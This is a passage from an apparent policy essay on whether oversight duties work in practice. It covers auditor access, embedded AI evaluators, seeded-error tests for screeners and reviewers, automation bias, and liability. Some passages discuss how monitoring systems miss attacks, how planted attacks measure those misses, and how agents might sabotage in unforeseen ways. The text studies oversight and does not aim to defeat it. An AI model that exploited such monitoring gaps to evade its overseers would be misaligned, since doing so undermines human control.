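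Duflo and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own auditors, many of whom reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The legal limit was the same for both groups, so the improvement came from the changes to the audits.

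In these studies, formal duties changed conduct where someone had to answer for a result, where compliance saved money, or where an independent person repeated the measurement. A provider that assesses its own hiring tool under Annex VI may face none of these pressures. The pollution studies also concerned something measurable, whereas people may disagree about whether a particular applicant should have been rejected.

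### Giving a duty of responsibility some content

The October 2026 study on risk responsibility published by the European Commission tries to make such a duty more specific by interpreting Commitment 8 of the code of practice, which sets out four responsibilities for systemic risk. In a large AI company, for example, a board committee might oversee the risk, the head of research might own it, a risk officer might support and monitor its management, and an internal auditor might provide assurance.

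The study examines the wording, context and purpose of the commitment, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and recommends priorities for providers. It focuses on how responsibilities are allocated, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for that area.

This checklist is a reasonable place to start, given what Kalev and colleagues found about responsibility. It may still share the weakness of other checklists, depending on what evidence is required for each item. A company can answer "Has the company named an internal auditor for systemic risk?" with just a name, so that question tests design. Asking which release decision the auditor's findings last changed tests operation, though a company with no recent disagreements could honestly answer "none".

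Commitment 8 also requires a healthy risk culture, in which the responsible people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. This is harder to check against a list, because a company can show that it has a channel for reporting concerns more easily than it can show that an engineer would use it just before a major release. The study's recommendations guide providers without creating new legal duties, so their effect will depend partly on whether the Commission asks for the same evidence when it enforces the Act.

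### What an auditor is allowed to see

An independent auditor can find only what the available access reveals. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the main kinds of access at a time when many outside evaluators could do little more than query a model:

- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see the outputs. The auditor of a hiring tool could submit two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.
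- White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal calculations. The auditor can search for failures more systematically, study what causes them, and train a copy further to uncover hidden abilities.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

An auditor with black-box access alone may miss a failure that only unusual inputs trigger. Casper and colleagues argued that developers could allow deeper access without revealing their secrets, for example by having auditors work through secure connections or on the developers' premises.

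Even complete access to a model isn't enough to check many architectural safeguards. Auditors also need to see the environment where it runs and observe the people who use it. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, inspecting the model's parameters would not have revealed the open internet connection, because the error was in the configuration of the test environment. Similarly, a hiring tool's parameters don't show whether recruiters read the CVs.

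Two recent schemes offer more of this kind of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

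OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's assessors resemble bank examiners in their day-to-day access but not in their legal power. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank can't switch to another authority because it dislikes a report. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and gave them access voluntarily. An assessor that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, much like the auditors in Gujarat, although it also benefits from a reputation for independence.

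How much the rights to redact and delay matter depends on what is removed and how long publication waits. Removing a working method for attacking a power station protects the public without affecting the assessor's conclusion, but removing a monitoring system's detection rate could leave readers unable to check the conclusion. Delay matters because models are in use for only a short time. If a model is in use for six months, the assessment takes two months and publication waits another three, customers can read the report only in the model's last month of use.

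An embedded assessor is still well placed to test whether a company follows its procedures in practice. An assessor with access to the records could pick 60 of OpenAI's serious security alerts at random and check whether staff followed the company's 30-minute rule. If staff broke the rule in one case in 20, there would be only about a 5% chance that all 60 passed. Assessors could run this check only if the scope each has agreed with OpenAI allows it. The sample would also exclude any attack that the monitoring failed to detect, since it would have produced no alert.

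## Rules that test whether a safeguard works

An assessor could plant attacks to learn how many a monitoring system misses, which its alerts alone can't show. Lawmakers could apply the same idea to human reviewers, so that an organisation complies only if its reviewers catch enough planted errors. They could also tie legal duties to a safeguard's effect by requiring proof that it works before anyone relies on it, requiring software that makes a forbidden step impossible, or making companies pay for the harm that gets through.

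### False weapons in real luggage

Airports already use seeded-error tests. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, but these are extremely rare, and people are worse at finding things they seldom see. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals that the weapon was fake, and the screener checks the bag again with the fake image removed. If the screener clears the bag, the system reports the miss.

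*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which the UK has kept in its own law, sets detailed rules for these tests. The system must give screeners no sign that a false image is coming, and must store each screener's results for at least a year. Screeners get an evaluation every six months, and the results must inform their later training. If an airport uses the images for on-the-job training, its library must hold at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat items.

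Screeners' scores on false weapons help to compare one screener with another, but they overstate how many real weapons screeners would catch. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied nearly 1.2 million false images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items in their bags. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners found the item 79% of the time, less often than they found the false images. But screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the false images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item.

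The score also has to rest on enough images. Reliability is the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill, not luck. Making a test k times as long changes its reliability from r to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As long as the average score stayed below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. A score with consequences for an individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. By the formula, going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many images. As average scores rose over the four years, screeners became harder to tell apart, and the number of images needed for 0.9 rose from 357 to 728 per half-year, which was more than any screener saw in the last half-year.

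### Planted errors in AI review

Data protection regulators have begun to suggest similar tests for people who review automated decisions. In a March 2025 draft, the Dutch regulator recommended giving reviewers misleading data or outputs to see whether they notice, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. The final guidelines came out that July, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The UK regulator's audit guidance, ICO's *Human review*, lists such "mystery shopping" as an option to consider. This guidance doesn't make the test a legal duty. Writing on behalf of a software vendor, Soares (2026) applies the idea to Article 14 in *Oversight is only as strong as the evidence behind it*, but describes it as a proposal, not a current requirement.

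Medical researchers have run such tests as experiments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast scans. Each scan came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

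| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of the planted cases wrong. When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at ordinary cases would have seen little sign of the difference.

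*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. A smaller study published in July 2026 used real mistakes made by a commercial AI tool. In cases where the tool had missed the cancer, the typical reader's detection rate was 71% without the tool and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Only ten readers took part, and only 14 cases were of this kind, but the comparison with unaided reading helps separate the tool's effect from the difficulty of the cases. These cancers were hard to see, since readers missed 29% of them without the tool, but the tool accounts for the further drop.

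### How many planted errors a rule would need

Suppose a law required each reviewer to catch more than 80% of errors. A reviewer with detection rate d catches n planted errors in a row with probability

d^n

if the errors are equally difficult and each catch is independent of the others. A reviewer who catches exactly 80% has a 5.5% chance of catching 13 in a row and a 4.4% chance of catching 14. The usual standard of 95% confidence allows at most a 5% chance of passing someone who isn't above the required rate, so 14 is the smallest number that will do. Equivalently, 14 catches out of 14 show a detection rate of at least 0.05^(1/14), or about 0.807.

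A stricter requirement needs a longer test, and so does any allowance for a miss:

| Detection rate to be exceeded | Planted errors needed if the reviewer misses none | Planted errors needed if the reviewer misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

These numbers are manageable where reviewers handle many cases. A recruiter who reviews 100 applications a day, two of them planted, would encounter 14 planted errors in seven working days and 59 in about six weeks. The organisation would have to remove the planted applications before they affected anyone's chances, just as the airport system removes the false weapon and shows the bag again.

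Short tests also fail many good reviewers. Someone who catches 90% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 14 in a row. An employer might respond by repeating the test until its reviewers pass. A reviewer who catches exactly 80% of errors and takes the test ten times has about a 36% chance of passing at least once. A rule would therefore have to count every attempt.

The rule would also have to limit false alarms, which a detection rate does not measure. Airports can measure them by inserting prepared images of harmless bags, and an employer could do the same with applications that the tool ranked correctly.

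Finally, the test should continue until the reviewer has corrected the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) observes that effective error detection depends on detectable errors, capable overseers and workable interventions. A recruiter who notices a bad ranking but can't change it would pass a test that only checks whether reviewers notice errors, but the applicant would be no better off.

### Recognisable tests and unforeseen errors

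Fourteen catches show little if the planted errors are easy to recognise as tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threat images from their own airport. After the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the images, 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for false weapons among loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. A screener who learns to look for badly placed images can score well and still overlook a real weapon.

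Screeners' familiarity with the images causes a similar problem. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) called for airports to enlarge and refresh their image libraries so that screeners would not learn to recognize the images. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Scores still rose, and the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from better skills and how much from greater familiarity.

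Employers that plant false CVs would face the same difficulty if the CVs all named invented universities. They could instead take a real CV they have already checked and change one detail. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes such a procedure for AI-assisted science. It also compares results with and without an explicit instruction to audit, which would show whether people find the error only when told to look. Covert tests by outsiders provide a further check, because staff can't learn one test designer's habits.

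A more fundamental weakness is that designers can plant only errors they have thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an AI agent might take, or every way it might fail. A reviewer might catch all the planted data leaks but miss a kind of sabotage nobody had imagined.

Records of later defects can help fill this gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in AI-generated research work, including how severe they are, how long they took to discover and whether a person had reviewed the work. Suppose a company's reviewers reject 60 faulty software changes and approve 40 others that are found to be faulty within six months. The reviewers caught at most 60% of the faulty changes, even if they caught every fault planted to test them. This method works only where defects are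 eventually discovered.

### Making the agency prove it first

A seeded-error test usually begins after an organisation has adopted a system. Green would require government agencies to justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it, and to assume that human oversight doesn't work until they have evidence that it does. None of the 41 policies he surveyed required anyone to test beforehand how people would work with the algorithm.

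The agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm or careful the reviewer, and Green cites calls to ban predictive policing on these grounds. Better oversight could even make an unjust system harder to challenge. For permitted uses, the answer would depend on how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people would also decide by default, and the algorithm could assist only where research shows that it helps.

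The report would then have to show that the planned oversight works. Green suggests starting with quick laboratory experiments on members of the public, to find obvious problems, and then testing the officials who will do the job. The agency would also need a plan to monitor them after launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm.

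The approval stage has a precedent in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under an ordinance passed in 2018, city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the City Council must discuss the technology at a public meeting and approve it. For US federal agencies, Green proposes extending the existing procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule, accepts comments and explains how it responded to them.

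The evidence stage is harder to carry out. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new screen layout raises its officials' detection rate from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of confirming that improvement, it would need nearly 400 planted cases for each layout, and more if the same few officials reviewed them all. A national tax authority could run such an experiment, but a town with three benefits officers could not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes thorough testing of agents as too expensive for most organisations that deploy them. The town would also find little existing evidence to use, since, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of largely artificial checking tasks.

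A vendor could spread the cost of testing over all its customers, but it would profit from a good result. Its findings also might not apply to every agency, because officials' responses to an algorithm depend partly on how their own office uses it. A public body that tested systems for many small agencies would reduce the cost and the conflict of interest. Each agency could then run short seeded-error tests on its own staff.

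Some of the European Commission's advisers have recommended moving in this direction. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the European Group on Ethics and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, calls for stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards where AI is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. It also recommends that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of their developers. Evaluating only the models, however, would not show whether the people overseeing them catch errors.

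Requiring proof first also causes harm when the algorithm is better than the officials it would assist. If it would have prevented 100 wrongful benefit refusals a month, a year of testing and public debate leads to 1,200 more. The agency may have to repeat some of this work when the vendor replaces the model. Even after public debate, a council can approve a popular tool that works badly. These are reasons to reserve the full procedure for high-stakes decisions, as Green does.

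### Software that makes a step impossible

Software can prevent some failures, so a reviewer doesn't have to catch them. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes building legal requirements into the structure that controls an AI agent, an approach it calls compliance by construction. Its example is quality control in drug manufacturing. When a raw material is found to be contaminated, staff must classify the problem, contain it, investigate the cause, propose corrective action and get approval for it from someone other than the investigator.

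An agent usually learns such a procedure from written instructions, which it may misread or ignore. In the proposed design, a formal map of the process determines which steps are available at each point, and the language model supplies only the content. At the classification step, for instance, the model must answer "minor", "major" or "critical". Software rejects any other answer and requires a notification to the authorities if the answer is "critical". The agent can't skip an approval, because the next step isn't available until someone has given it.

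Automatic trading limits work on the same principle when they reject an order before it reaches an exchange. The principle appeals to regulators because an inspector can check one map of the process instead of searching thousands of records for a missing approval. The map may also be small enough to analyse completely, as Anderson's third condition for a reference monitor requires.

Rombach and colleagues concede that the design ensures the order of steps but not the quality of the judgements made at each one. If the language model classifies a dangerous contamination as "minor", the software requires no notification, and the case can complete the process without breaking a rule. The software can ensure that a manager approves the corrective action, but not that the manager reads it. It also cannot formally verify that the action addresses the real cause, because that requires judgement.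 Rombach and colleagues would therefore keep separate monitoring for such errors and send uncertain cases to a person.

The approach also requires a formal map of the process. Drug manufacturers already maintain these maps, but many other organisations don't, and an agent with an open-ended task has no fixed sequence of steps to enforce. The paper sets out a research agenda and acknowledges that the approach has not yet been demonstrated in practice.

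### Paying for the harm

Under liability rules, a company chooses its own safeguards and pays if people suffer harm. A company that expects to pay has a reason to measure whether its reviewers catch errors, and to replace ineffective review with a better safeguard.

This incentive is weak if few victims can win a claim. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people, each of whom loses €20,000. Better review would cost the company €1 million and prevent half of these rejections, avoiding €10 million of harm. But if only 1% of the victims sue successfully, the company pays €200,000 in total. Better review would save it half of that, €100,000, so the company does better financially by leaving the tool as it is.

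The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, would have made such claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. One of the listed faults was failing to design a high-risk system so that people could oversee it effectively. A company could therefore have owed damages over a review step that gave people no effective oversight, even if no regulator had noticed the problem. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

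The remaining legal options depend on the kind of harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and doesn't require victims to prove fault. It also allows courts to order disclosure of evidence and, in some circumstances, to presume that a product was defective. But it provides compensation only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost job or loan. A rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or national rules on fault, which differ between member states.

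Liability is also a poor deterrent for disasters that cost more than the developer is worth, because a bankrupt developer can't compensate its victims. Even a company that bears its own losses may not find the weakness in time. Knight Capital didn't connect its $2 million limit to its trading system, though it had every financial reason to do so.

### What formal duties still achieve

The case for formal duties is stronger than their record so far might suggest. A rule that requires a named overseer gives colleagues, regulators and courts someone to question. Kalev and colleagues' study of diversity measures suggests that making someone responsible can affect results.

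Record-keeping duties also make later scrutiny possible. Journalists relied on Cigna's internal records to show how quickly its doctors signed denials. The ICO expects organisations to log what human reviewers considered and how they challenged automated decisions. Without such a log, a court would have to rely mainly on the reviewer's memory.

A duty can also build expertise. An organisation that has had to appoint and train reviewers has people who know which errors are plausible and can help design a seeded-error test.

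Lawmakers can then tighten the duty, as they did in airport security. The European Commission's 2008 regulation amended rules from 2003 to add performance requirements for threat image projection, with a suggested review at least every two years. The requirements are in a secret annex so that smugglers can't exploit them, but this also prevents the public from judging how demanding they are. The standard on human oversight under the AI Act could develop similarly, first requiring providers to document tests for automation bias and later setting a minimum detection rate. But Edelman's research suggests that courts might come to accept the documents as sufficient before anyone raises the standard.

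Formal duties are also sometimes the best available option, because rules based on results work badly when harm is rare, delayed or hard to measure. If a system runs n times without a disaster, the true rate of disasters could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without one. If AI gradually erodes radiologists' skills, a hospital may have nobody left who can read scans well without AI by the time the missed cancers appear in the statistics. Where people dispute the right answer, as in hiring, a minimum detection rate means little.

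In such cases a regulator can still require a specific precaution whose effect doesn't depend on judgement. For example, it can order a company to cut off internet access when testing a dangerous model, without first estimating how often such models attack outside systems.
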